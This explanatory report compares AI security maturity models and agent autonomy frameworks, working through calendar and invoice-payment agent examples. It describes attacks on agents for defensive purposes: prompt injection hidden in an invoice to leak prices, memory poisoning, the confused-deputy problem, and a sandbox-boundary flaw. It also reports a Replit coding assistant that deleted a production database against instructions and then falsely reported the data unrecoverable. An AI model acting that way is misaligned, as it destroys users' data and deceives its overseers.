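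Both SANS and the Alliance advise against making the top level everyone's goal. The Alliance describes level 5 as a fully automated, self-improving programme, and thinks most organisations shouldn't aim for it in most categories. The step up from level 4 is often steep, and for many uses of AI the extra reduction in risk doesn't justify the cost. For many enterprises, the Alliance suggests level 3 or 4 across the foundational and structural categories, with level 4 or 5 only in the few that matter most to them. Smaller organisations might start with level 2 or 3. Cochran recommends targets ranging from stage 2 for a company that only uses basic AI features in bought software to stage 5 for one that markets itself on its AI security.

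This advice seems right, but it is often forgotten. Cycode, a security vendor, complains in *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) that level 5 has usually become the target by the time a model reaches a steering committee. A company can avoid this by writing down, for each category, which deployment needs the target level and what could go wrong without it. If nobody can name a deployment, the target is probably too high.

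### What counts as evidence, and who checks it

The four models differ most in how thoroughly assessors check the evidence. An AIMA assessment can be light or detailed. In the light version, according to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, assessors answer yes-or-no questions from interviews and documents, with little checking. In the detailed version, they also confirm that the activities happen and collect figures on how well they work. Two companies can therefore both report an AIMA level when only one has tested its answers.

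Accounts of AIMA's scoring also differ. According to SecurityCareers.help, a company reaches a level in a practice only if it answers yes to every question up to that level. A plus sign, as in "1+", marks partial progress towards the next level. Meucci (2025), in *AI Inside*, lists four possible answers, worth 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. This account carries some weight because Meucci leads the AIMA project.

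The choice matters when a control is nearly complete. Suppose a practice has four questions at level 1, and a company fully meets three and mostly meets the fourth. With yes-or-no answers, it hasn't reached level 1. With graded answers, somebody who averages them gets:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.66) / 4 = 0.915

That looks like a near pass. If the missing part is the one agent without an owner, the yes-or-no result is the more useful warning. Graded answers are better for tracking improvement, since a team can see its score rise before it finishes the work.

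The Alliance sets one to three objectives for each category at each level from 2 to 5, for a total of 48 to 144. For each objective, a companion document lists what an assessor should look at, such as logs, configurations, registry entries and training records, and explains why meeting the objective suggests that the company has the rest of that level's capabilities. The Alliance chose objectives that tell one level from another, not a full set of controls, so a company that meets one is likely, but not certain, to be at or near that level.

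The Alliance expects a company to start with a self-assessment that takes about half an hour and then work through the objectives in detail. A supplier that reports its "AISMM levels" could have based them on either step. The Alliance also lets companies replace an objective with one that suits them better, provided it represents the same level. This is sensible for planning but makes companies' results harder to compare, so a customer should ask a supplier which objectives it changed.

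CMMI AIM is the only one of the four built around formal appraisals by outsiders. ISACA says its pilot evaluated IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC). Taking part in the pilot does not mean an organisation holds a rating. GTSC, for example, says in ISACA's *Case Study* that the pilot helps it prepare for a benchmark appraisal in 2027.

In late November, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* that Infosys had become the first organisation to receive an AIM level 5. The appraisal firm Benchmarked sampled more than 1,000 projects across service lines and regions, which is a much broader check than a questionnaire. But the appraisal covered the use of AI across software engineering and service delivery, so a customer can't use it to judge whether a particular Infosys agent has the right permissions.

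### How SANS turns answers into a stage

SANS is the only one of the two security models from May 2026 that produces a single overall figure. The calculation has five steps:

1. The company answers five questions in each pillar, scoring each answer from 0 to 5.
2. It lowers any answer above 2 to 2 if it has no document, policy or metric to support it.
3. It works out a score from 0 to 5 for each pillar.
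4. It takes a weighted average of the three pillar scores.
5. It applies two caps, which can lower the result.

The second step can make a large difference. Suppose a company believes it deserves a 4 on all five Protect questions, but has documents to support only three. The two undocumented answers drop to 2. If the pillar score is the mean of the answers, Protect falls from 4 to 3.2, even though the company's security hasn't changed.

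The weights in the fourth step depend on the industry. By default, Protect and Govern count for 35 per cent each and Utilize for 30 per cent. Cochran raises Govern to 40 per cent for government and defence, and to 45 per cent for education and research.

The two caps limit the overall stage when pillar scores are uneven. Under the Governance Floor Rule, the overall stage can be at most one above the Govern score. Under the Minimum Pillar Rule, it can be at most one above the lowest pillar score.

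Suppose company A has skilled engineers and almost no AI policy. It scores 4 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 1 for Govern. With the default weights, its average is:

(0.35 × 4) + (0.30 × 5) + (0.35 × 1) = 3.25

Company B has good policies and an impressive AI-assisted security team, but protects its own agents poorly. It scores 2 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 4 for Govern:

(0.35 × 2) + (0.30 × 5) + (0.35 × 4) = 3.6

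The caps then reduce both results.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect, Utilize, Govern | 4, 5, 1 | 2, 5, 4 |
| Weighted average | 3.25 | 3.6 |
| Limit from the Governance Floor Rule | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Limit from the Minimum Pillar Rule | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Final stage | 2 | 3 |

The cap lowers company A by more than a full stage. It lowers company B by one stage if 3.6 is rounded up to stage 4, but has no effect if 3.6 is rounded down to stage 3.

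A different industry profile wouldn't help company A. With Govern weighted at 45 per cent, its average would be between 2.65 and 3.2, depending on how the other two pillars share the remaining 55 per cent, but the cap would still put it at 2.

### How far the caps repair the average

Like any average of ordinal scores, the SANS average treats the steps between scores as equal, so moving from 1 to 2 in Govern counts as much as moving from 4 to 5 in Protect. The descriptions of those scores don't support this. The average also lets a strength offset an unrelated weakness. Company B's skill at using AI to hunt for attackers raises its average from 3.0, the mean of Protect and Govern, to 3.6.

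The caps limit the damage quite well. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, and the Minimum Pillar Rule keeps the result from going more than one stage higher. So the result always falls in a narrow range:

lowest pillar ≤ final result ≤ lowest pillar + 1

If company B scores 2 for Protect, its overall score will be from 2 to 3, whatever its other scores and the weights. The weights affect only where it falls in that range. The Governance Floor Rule never changes the result when a company applies it alongside the Minimum Pillar Rule to the same scores. Govern can't be lower than the lowest pillar, so the Minimum Pillar Rule is always at least as strict. The governance rule may still help explain to a board why the company's score is low.

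But one stage can matter a great deal. Suppose company B's policy allows an agent to send invitations without approval once the company reaches stage 3. The company passes even though its Protect score is 2, which may mean that only some of its agents have their own credentials. Most people who write such a policy would not intend to allow that.

The caps also can't detect a weakness inside a pillar, because they compare only whole pillars. Suppose a company's Protect answers are 4 for inventory, supply chain, adversarial testing and secure development, but 1 for agent identity because its agents share credentials with its staff. The mean is 3.4, and nothing in the final stage would show that credentials are shared.

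The evidence rule and the caps together leave a less obvious gap, because an answer without documents can still score 2. A company could score 2 for everything in Govern without producing any documents, and the caps would allow it an overall stage of 3. If company A did this, its average would rise to 3.6 and its final stage from 2 to 3. SANS describes a company with 2s in Govern as having an AI owner without formal authority and acknowledging AI risks only informally, which seems inconsistent with a stage called "Defined / Risk-Informed". Companies also have the most to gain from exaggerating their scores in their lowest pillar.

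A simple fix is to use the lowest relevant answer instead of the average. For the calendar agent, the company could require at least a 3 for inventory, agent identity, adversarial testing and incident response, and ignore the total. The drawback is that one wrong answer can decide the result, so checking the answers matters more.

### Whether self-assessed scores are reliable

The SANS questionnaire takes about ten minutes. Respondents apply the evidence rule to themselves, and nobody else looks at the documents. The rule helps an honest company avoid fooling itself, but it does little to stop a supplier that wants a good score from overstating its controls.

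The case of one US defence contractor allows a direct comparison between a self-assessed score and an outsider's. Contractors that handle sensitive government information score themselves against 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the US Department of Justice, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. The company didn't correct its reported score until June 2023, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

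The difference was 246 points on a scale 313 points wide. This is one case, and it became public because the government pursued it, so the typical error is probably much smaller. But it shows that a score near the top of a detailed, requirement-by-requirement scale can be almost entirely wrong, even when the company is legally required to report it accurately. The AI questionnaires are shorter and carry no such requirement. The Defense Department has since set up a certification programme in which outsiders assess many of its contractors.

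For AI, the evidence comes from surveys and is less direct. Cycode cites figures in which 90 per cent of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI, while 59 per cent confirmed or suspected "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval). If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 49 per cent gave both answers. Those answers can be consistent, because a company with good monitoring might find unapproved tools, but a company that only suspects them can't have a full inventory. In Cycode's own survey of 400 organisations, all had AI-generated code, and only 19 per cent claimed complete visibility of where and how they used AI. Cycode sells tools for finding unapproved AI, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

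Its explanation is still convincing. Most maturity assessments start with an inventory, and people can't report agents they don't know about, so even honest respondents will tend to score too high. Respondents also sometimes score too low. SecurityCareers.help warns assessors not to answer no just because another part of the company handles an activity, which is an easy mistake for a team that never sees the central security staff at work.

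Nobody should rely on a control they can't check, so documented evidence for stage 2 is generally a better basis for a decision about autonomy than an undocumented claim to stage 3. In a press release for its model, the SANS Institute (2026) goes too far when it claims that a 30-person company with such evidence is in a stronger position than an enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents. The enterprise's security might be excellent, but nobody can tell without the documents.

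Cycode usefully proposes that, for each claim, the company write down what would prove it and who could produce that proof within one business day. If nothing would prove the claim, the company leaves the score blank, which is more informative than an ambiguous 2. For the claim "we review the calendar agent's permissions every month", the proof might be the last three dated reviews, and the person might be the deputy who carried out one of them.

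A company can also have two people score the same questions separately, then compare answers. If the engineer who runs the agent gives its credentials a 4 and a colleague in another team gives them a 2, they should look at the account settings together. This takes an hour or two and finds many of the disagreements an outside assessor would find. It won't catch mistakes both people make, such as leaving out an agent neither has heard of.

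### Publishers with something to sell

Three of the four publishers earn money from services connected to their models:

- SANS ends its questionnaire with an offer to discuss the results with an adviser, who can map out a training path.
- The CMMI Institute offers courses and certifications for practitioners and appraisers, and licensed partners carry out the appraisals.
- The Alliance uses its model as the foundation of a roadmap for enterprise members, as Mogull explains.

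OWASP is a non-profit and gives AIMA away, although Meucci also runs a company, Synapsed.ai, that researches the security of language models.

These interests don't make the models wrong. The Alliance's advice not to chase level 5 would be strange if it only wanted to sell more help. The interests matter more when someone uses a rating to win business. Meucci's slides on choosing an AI supplier rank a certificate from an AIMA assessment above the supplier's own internal report. That makes sense only if someone other than the supplier did the assessment, and AIMA allows companies to assess themselves.

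Outside appraisals can involve overlapping roles too. ISACA lists IBM Consulting both as the sponsor of the group that wrote AIM's content and as an organisation evaluated in the pilot. Infosys, another pilot organisation, says it contributed to the content and the assessment method. Benchmarked, which later rated Infosys at level 5, also contributed to the pilot. In a new field, the same few specialists often write the standard and apply it, and nothing suggests that the Infosys rating was improper. But an appraisal of a company that had no part in designing AIM would be stronger evidence that the method works as intended.

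### Choosing a model for one agent

For the calendar agent, the Alliance's model is probably the best starting point because it gives each category a separate level and includes evidence lists that another team can use. The company could grade identity and access management, application security, monitoring and incident response for this one agent, and leave the other eight categories for its yearly review. It would then have a short profile to compare with what the agent needs.

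The SANS questionnaire is quicker and works well as a first look, provided the company keeps the individual answers and doesn't rely on the final stage. It needs an extra question about stopping the agent. AIMA makes more sense if the company is building the agent itself and also has to deal with privacy and fairness. A CMMI AIM appraisal is too much work for one internal agent. It is more useful for a supplier whose customers want an outside opinion, and those customers should ask which domains the appraisal covered.

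Whichever model the company picks, it should keep using it for a while. If it scores 2 on the SANS questionnaire this year and reaches level 3 in the Alliance's model next year, it has learned almost nothing about whether its controls improved. The Alliance considers a yearly reassessment reasonable, with quarterly checks on the most important gaps. Cycode thinks a year is too long for AI and suggests updating the inventory and other evidence continuously, even if the company calculates a score only once a year. That seems better for agents, since an inventory of them can be out of date within days.

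## Describing what an AI system may do and how independently

An organisation should describe a planned deployment before it looks at its maturity score. Otherwise, people who know that the organisation scored 3 have a reason to make the agent sound as if it falls within the limits for that score. The description should treat permissions with particular care. "Excessive agency" (roughly, a system's ability to do more than its job requires) rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language models, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026).

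### The four AWS scopes

The matrix that AWS published in November 2025 sorts agents into four scopes. AWS illustrates each with a version of the same calendar assistant:

- **Scope 1, no agency:** an employee asks for a meeting time. The agent searches the calendars and suggests one, and the employee creates the invitation by hand.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency:** the agent suggests a time and offers to send the invitation, but sends it only if the employee approves.
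- **Scope 3, supervised agency:** the employee asks for a meeting, and the agent books the best slot without checking again.
- **Scope 4, full agency:** nobody asks. Another agent summarises a web conference, and the calendar agent sees in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday. It finds a free slot and books it.

An agent that can't change anything is in scope 1. An agent that can make changes is in scope 2 if a person approves every change that matters. Without that approval, it is in scope 3 if a person starts each task and in scope 4 if it starts tasks itself. Removing the approval step from a calendar assistant therefore moves it from scope 2 to scope 3.

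AWS describes scope 3 as having high agency as well as high autonomy, even though this assistant's permissions haven't changed. The two always rise together in the matrix, although AWS says that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticises this using the example of a fraud-detection agent that examines millions of transactions a day but can only raise alerts. It is read-only, like an agent in scope 1, but starts its own work, like one in scope 4, so neither scope fits. Huang also objects to the name "no agency", because a read-only agent still chooses what to look up and how to combine what it finds, which can be enough to expose confidential data.

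Huang proposes a grid with two scales, one for whether the agent can read, write or do both, and one for how independently it works. The grid is an improvement, but its risk score is less convincing. Huang rates the agent from 1 to 3 on each scale and multiplies the two values. The fraud-detection agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, and an agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang describes the fraud-detection agent as the lower risk of the two. Multiplying ranks is unreliable for the same reason as averaging maturity levels, so it seems better to record access and independence separately.

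### How the required controls grow

AWS lists controls for each scope in six areas. The table gives a selection in plainer words.

| Area | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Users and services log in, with read-only access. | The system also verifies who is approving. | The agent has its own identity, and people delegate authority to it. | The system keeps rechecking identities, including the agent's. |
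| Data and memory | Basic permissions cover files and other resources. | The agent has mostly read-only access, and people approve changes. | The agent gets extra access only when a task needs it. | The system continuously checks access against the agent's behaviour. |
| Logging | Logs cover local activity and changes. | Logs cover each recommendation and each human decision. | Logs cover every action and the reasoning behind it. | Software searches continuous logs for patterns. |
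| Agent and model | The system isolates processes and checks inputs and outputs. | A gateway blocks unapproved actions. | Tools run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. | Software detects and contains unusual behaviour. |
| Boundaries | Limits are fixed. | People approve any change to the limits. | The system evaluates limits while the agent works. | Limits adjust themselves. |
| Orchestration (coordinating steps and tools) | The agent follows fixed steps and uses few systems. | The agent can use tools only after approval. | The agent chooses tools across several systems. | Several agents coordinate and find new services. |

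In scope 2, safety depends mainly on the approval, so many of the controls protect it. AWS recommends that approvers log in with more than one factor, that the system sign each approval cryptographically and that approvals expire. A signature can tie the approval to one exact invitation, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless meeting and then add an outside guest. Expiry prevents anyone from reusing last month's approval.

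In scope 3, nobody checks an action beforehand, so the controls have to work while the agent is running. AWS asks for clear limits at the start of each task, real-time monitoring, a baseline of normal behaviour and an automatic kill switch. For scope 4, AWS adds an override that the agent can't tamper with and a mechanism that halts operations when confidence drops. People approve fewer actions, but AWS expects them to put much more effort into auditing and validating the agent, which would use up some of the time saved on approvals.

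AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter reference page, warns about two risks that are easy to miss in a calendar assistant. The first is the "confused deputy" problem, in which somebody uses an agent to do what they aren't entitled to do themselves. For example, an intern who can't open the director's calendar might ask the assistant what the director is doing on Thursday. The second is memory poisoning. An attacker might get the assistant to store a false memory that finance meetings always include a certain outside address, which would affect every later finance meeting.

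The scope 4 column should be read with caution because its orchestration entries mostly describe what a more powerful agent does. One of these abilities, finding new services, itself needs to be controlled. Self-adjusting limits also fit badly with AWS's advice elsewhere to put fixed, fully specified controls outside the agent. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports a flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, that let the agent's output redefine the boundary of its sandbox. For the few limits that matter most, a fixed number that only a person can change is probably safer, even in scope 4.

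The matrix specifies which controls an agent needs, but not how reliably the organisation has to carry them out. A maturity level measures that reliability.

### Who built the system

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, instead classifies deployments into adoption tiers, based on who built the system and which trust boundaries it crosses. A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parties that don't fully control each other. Infosecurity Magazine lists six tiers, AT0 to AT5, on a scale that extends to multi-agent and federated systems. The descriptions below follow the magazine's account, and the finance department examples are illustrative.

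| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval | A clerk pastes invoices into a personal chatbot account. |
| AT1 | An assistant that the vendor built into a product and fully controls | The accounting software has a "summarise" button. |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code | The company connects its invoice archive to an AI search service. |
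| AT3 | An agent that staff configure without writing code, and that acts on real data | An analyst builds an approval reminder in a no-code tool. |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | An agent writes a script to match invoices with bank records, and runs it. |
| AT5 | An agent that the organisation built, with its own choice of identity, tools and boundaries | The company's engineers build an agent that pays invoices. |
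| Above AT5 | Multi-agent and federated systems, where "federated" usually means that different organisations control the parts | The company's agent settles a disputed invoice with the supplier's agent. |

The tiers help identify who can fix a problem. At AT1, the vendor controls the assistant, so the customer may be able to do little more than switch it off or ask the vendor for a change. At AT5, the company can narrow the agent's access itself and is solely responsible for doing so.

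A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. An AT5 agent that can only read one folder is probably safer than an AT4 agent with a developer's full cloud privileges. AT0 is an odd start to the scale, because it describes what the organisation knows rather than what the tool does. An unapproved coding agent belongs in AT0, but it can do everything an approved one in AT4 can. When a company finds such a tool, it should record both that the tool was unapproved and which tier matches its capabilities.

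The tiers also don't show how independently an agent works. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, OWASP holds that agents in any category can range from supervised to fully autonomous. OWASP combines the tiers with governance levels in a matrix, which is one factor in deciding how much autonomy to allow.

### Three versions of an invoice agent

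A payment agent shows the differences between these schemes better than a calendar assistant, because its mistakes cost money. Suppose a company builds an agent to handle the invoices its suppliers send by email. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account from each invoice. It then compares the invoice with the company's supplier records, schedules a payment through the bank and emails the supplier a confirmation.

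The company is considering three versions of the agent. In the approval version, a clerk gives the agent one invoice at a time and approves each payment before the agent schedules it. In the batch version, the clerk starts the agent every Friday, and it schedules payments for all of that week's invoices without further approval. In the email-triggered version, the agent starts on its own when an invoice arrives and schedules the payment.

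According to the CMMI Institute, CMMI AIM has three usage scenarios. In "support augmentation", AI assists people with an activity. In "verified augmentation", AI performs the activity with human oversight, and in "fully autonomous" use, the system performs it independently. The approval version is verified augmentation. The batch version is harder to classify because "human oversight" could mean that the clerk reads the finished list of payments or only that the clerk pressed the start button.

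*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), by the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, makes finer distinctions. It proposes six levels, from 0 to 5, as a sketch for discussion. At level 1, a person approves every action. At level 2, a person approves a plan or a batch of actions, and the agent carries it out. At level 3, the agent decides within set boundaries and refers anything outside them to a person. At level 4, people only monitor the agent and step in if they see a problem. Reavis thinks level 5, where the agent can set its own goals, isn't suitable for any company today.

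| | Approval version | Batch version | Email-triggered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS scope | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| OWASP tier | AT5 | AT5 | AT5 |
| CMMI AIM scenario | Verified augmentation | Verified augmentation or fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Reavis's level | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| First chance to notice a wrong payment | Before the agent schedules it | When somebody checks the batch | When somebody checks the bank's list of payments |

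The batch version is at Reavis's level 2 if the clerk sees the list of suppliers and amounts before starting the agent. It is at level 3 if the clerk starts the agent without checking the list and the agent works within limits, such as a maximum amount. AWS puts both in scope 3, but in the first case the clerk has a chance to notice an invoice from a supplier the company has never used. The email-triggered version is at level 3 if it refers large or unusual invoices to a person, and at level 4 if it pays everything while someone monitors it. Reavis asks whether any AI should have level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, and leaves each organisation to decide.

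Scope 4 seems an odd fit for the invoice agent, which has a narrow job and neither the comprehensive system access nor the ability to improve itself that AWS associates with that scope. The agent is in Scope 4 only because an email can start it. That still matters a good deal for security, since anyone who knows the company's invoice address can decide when the agent runs, including outside working hours.

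A company might well choose something between these versions, with an agent that reads each email on arrival and queues a proposed payment for the clerk to approve. Scope 2 is the closest AWS scope because the agent can't pay anything without approval, but it's not an exact fit because in scope 2 a person starts the work. Strangers can send this agent text at any time, so it also needs the monitoring that AWS recommends for agents that start work on their own.

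### What the labels leave out

Two agents can have the same labels in all these schemes but differ greatly in the harm they could do. Much of the difference comes from four other properties: whether people can undo the agent's actions, how many actions it takes per hour, how sensitive its data is, and whether its combined abilities let an attacker steal data.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from six cybersecurity agencies, tells organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*). Reversibility often depends on time. A company may be able to cancel a scheduled payment until the bank sends it, but afterwards it has to ask for the money back. A description that calls payments "reversible" is therefore incomplete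 unless it states how many hours someone has to cancel them.

The company should test this by cancelling a payment, and shouldn't rely on what the agent reports. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case, involving no attacker, in which a coding assistant on the software platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data.

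The number of actions per hour determines how far a mistake can spread before anyone notices. Suppose the email-triggered version can schedule 20 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, and an accountant checks the bank's list every four hours. The most it could wrongly schedule between checks is:

20 × $5,000 × 4 = $400,000

This uses the maximum payment rather than the average because an attacker would choose the amount. If the bank waits until the next day to send the payments, the accountant can still cancel them all. If it sends them immediately, all $400,000 could be lost. A daily limit of $50,000 in the bank's system would reduce the possible loss to that amount, but the agent would remain in scope 4.

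Speed also matters when a clerk must approve each payment. At 200 payments an hour, the clerk has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to compare an account number with the one on file. A system nominally in scope 2 is then operating closer to scope 3. Read-only agents also need volume limits. For the fraud-detection agent, Huang suggests a maximum of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when a single session opens more than 50,000 customer records.

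An agent with access to sensitive data can cause harm even if it changes nothing. The invoice agent can see suppliers' bank details and the prices the company has negotiated, which could help a competitor. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice rules out all three versions of the invoice agent. A company that goes ahead should at least record why it is departing from the advice.

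Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out are a dangerous combination, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The combination is dangerous because, as Help Net Security explains, a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one stream, with no reliable way to mark which parts are commands. An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to look up a rival supplier's prices and include them in its confirmation email. The invoice is the untrusted content, the supplier records are the private data, and the email is the way to send the prices out.

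Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security describes it, limits an agent that works without human approval to two of the three properties. An agent with all three needs a person in the loop. All three versions of the invoice agent have all three properties, but only the approval version has a person checking its actions. In that version, the clerk has to approve the confirmation email as well as the payment, because the email could otherwise leak the prices.

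The company could remove the agent's ability to write emails and have the accounting system send a standard confirmation instead. It should also check the payment reference, the short text that the recipient sees, because an agent that writes the reference can put data in it. These changes make data theft much harder, but they don't prevent the agent from paying a fraudster, because a false invoice needs only a believable supplier name and a new account number.

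It therefore helps to describe each kind of action separately. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, recommends setting autonomy separately for actions such as reading data, sending email and deleting records. Its example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a genuine message. For the email-triggered invoice agent, a description by action might look like this:

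| Action | Who decides | Can the company undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Read an incoming invoice | The agent | There is nothing to undo, but the text may contain hidden instructions. |
| Schedule a payment to an account on file | The agent, up to $5,000 | Yes, until the bank sends the money. |
| Change a supplier's account on file | A clerk, after phoning the supplier on a known number | Yes, but payments go to the wrong account until somebody notices. |
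| Send a confirmation | The accounting system, using fixed wording | No. |

The agent is still in scope 4 because it can make payments that nobody started or approved. But a false invoice with a new account number now has to get past a clerk and a phone call, and none of the scope, tier or scenario labels would have shown that.

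## Deciding how much autonomy the measured level supports

Once a company has graded its controls and described the agent it wants to run, it must decide whether the controls are good enough for that agent. The most direct published method is the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, a matrix in OWASP's June 2026 report. It combines adoption tiers, from shadow AI to agents the company builds itself, with levels of governance, and some combinations amount to "do not deploy".

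### OWASP's matrix

Infosecurity Magazine describes governance levels 0 to 3, and VPN Central adds a level 4.

| Level | Name | How the organisation governs its agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware and ad hoc | It doesn't recognise that agents bring risks of their own. Staff experiment without policies, and logging is minimal. |
| 1 | Experimentation without guardrails | It runs small pilots with no defined limits on autonomy and no rules for when an agent must refer a decision to a person. Nobody is clearly accountable. |
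| 2 | Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | A person must take part in high-impact decisions, and governance has a named owner. Logs exist, but monitoring is only periodic. |
| 3 | Integrated, continuous oversight | It sorts work by risk and sets autonomy to match. Live dashboards show unusual behaviour, kill switches can pause agents, and software enforces the policies. |
| 4 | Adaptive governance | It keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and regulations change. |

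VPN Central has different names for levels 1 and 2, "initial awareness" and "managed governance", so a supplier that claims an OWASP level should also say what it does at that level. Because the levels cover a company's governance of agents in general, OWASP level 2 is not the same as CMMI level 2 for a single control.

Each combination of a level and a tier has a colour. Green means the governance matches the deployment. Yellow means the security and governance teams may not have full oversight, and red means the company is running agents without the governance they need. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report, warned, "Don't operate in the red cells." Infosecurity Magazine explains the colours but doesn't list each cell's colour, so a company needs to look up its combination in OWASP's table.

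At level 1, nobody has decided what the invoice agent may do alone or when it must ask, so even the approval version is hard to justify. Level 2 requires a person to take part in high-impact decisions, which rules out the email-triggered version if the company counts a $5,000 payment as high-impact. Periodic monitoring would also suit that version badly, because it can schedule payments all night. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the email-triggered version is worth considering.

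When governance falls short, OWASP says the company can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. Fogel argues that because agents work at machine speed, monitoring must too, and adding more traditional controls isn't enough. For example, if an accountant checks the bank's list every two hours instead of every four, the most the invoice agent could wrongly schedule between checks falls from $400,000 to $200,000. A $50,000 daily limit in the bank's system would hold the total to $50,000 a day, even when nobody is awake to check.

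Reducing an agent's permissions is usually faster than improving the controls. An engineer can remove a permission in an afternoon, while a team may need months of records to show that it runs a control reliably. It often makes sense to start with fewer permissions and improve the controls while the agent runs.

Refusing the agent altogether also carries risk. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, argues that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability". A clerk who can't get an approved tool may paste invoices into a personal chatbot account, and many companies wouldn't notice. Only 37 per cent of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI, according to IBM figures from OWASP's report, cited by Help Net Security.

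The matrix doesn't always show when a company has applied the second remedy. All three versions of the invoice agent are in tier AT5 because the company built them. If the company puts the approval step back, it has done what OWASP recommends, but the agent stays in the same cell. Some reductions do change the tier. For example, an AT4 agent that can no longer run code moves out of AT4. The matrix is therefore useful for finding the agents that need attention first, but not for deciding how much autonomy a particular agent should have.

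### Whether a low level should block a deployment

OWASP's red cells work as a veto. The Cloud Security Alliance has no equivalent, because it thinks no single level is right for every organisation, or even for every part of one. A product team that runs agents in production will probably be ahead of a business unit that has just switched on an office assistant, but the Alliance thinks both can be at an appropriate level. The closest it comes to setting a minimum is its warning that the rest of its model is "mostly aspirational" if governance and identity aren't working.

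AWS sets no maturity threshold either, so a company could in principle install everything in the scope 4 column on a Monday and launch on the Tuesday. An independent wiki's page, *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, tries to fill this gap. It suggests the typical maturity levels at which a company could responsibly deploy each scope:

- **Scope 1:** level 1 or 2
- **Scope 2:** level 2 or 3
- **Scope 3:** level 3 or 4
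- **Scope 4:** level 4 or above

These ranges are one wiki's judgement, and they overlap. A company at level 3 could use them to justify either scope 2 or scope 3, and it often has to choose between those two.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by six cybersecurity agencies, is more cautious. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, reports that it advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature. A company can't remove that condition by raising its own maturity level, because better evaluation methods depend on progress in the whole field.

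Much of the disagreement comes from the documents' different purposes. The Alliance wants to help a security chief decide where to invest, and AWS wants to help an engineer decide what to build. Someone who has to approve or refuse an agent needs a rule for when to refuse. Teams can reasonably be at different levels, as the Alliance says, but that doesn't mean a team at level 1 should run a payment agent. A veto therefore seems sensible, as long as it depends on the right grade.

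### The objection that maturity and risk are separate

The main objection to any such veto is that the maturity of a security programme and the risk of a system are separate variables, which *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* calls "orthogonal". A company can run a scope 4 agent with a level 1 programme, or have a level 5 programme and never let an agent act at all.

In one hypothetical case, a bank whose level 4 security programme has an approval board and excellent records approves an agent that reads email from anyone and can pay any account. In another, a three-person accounting firm has no AI policy, but its agent only summarises a read-only copy of last month's invoices on a machine with no internet connection, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary. A rule based on the programme's grade would allow the bank's agent and forbid the firm's, even though the bank's could do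 far more harm.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, makes a related criticism of maturity models for agents. It argues that these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely the company has adopted them, but that none assesses whether those activities suit the ways an agent with a given degree of agency fails. The bank's approval board might be an example, since it meets monthly and can review a design but can do nothing about a fraudulent invoice that arrives on a Saturday.

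AWS's advice also supports the accounting firm's case. AWS recommends putting fixed controls outside the agent, and calls them a "security box". Every interaction between the agent and the outside world passes through the box, so a firm with a good one needs to worry much less about prompt injection.

I think this objection is right about the programme's overall grade but not about grading itself. The firm's agent is safe only while it stays isolated. Suppose a contractor connects the machine to the internet to install an update and forgets to disconnect it, and two months later somebody lets the agent email its summaries to clients. Each change is small, and nobody at the firm is responsible for noticing it. The firm needs few controls, but they have to keep working through staff changes and busy weeks, which is what a maturity level measures.

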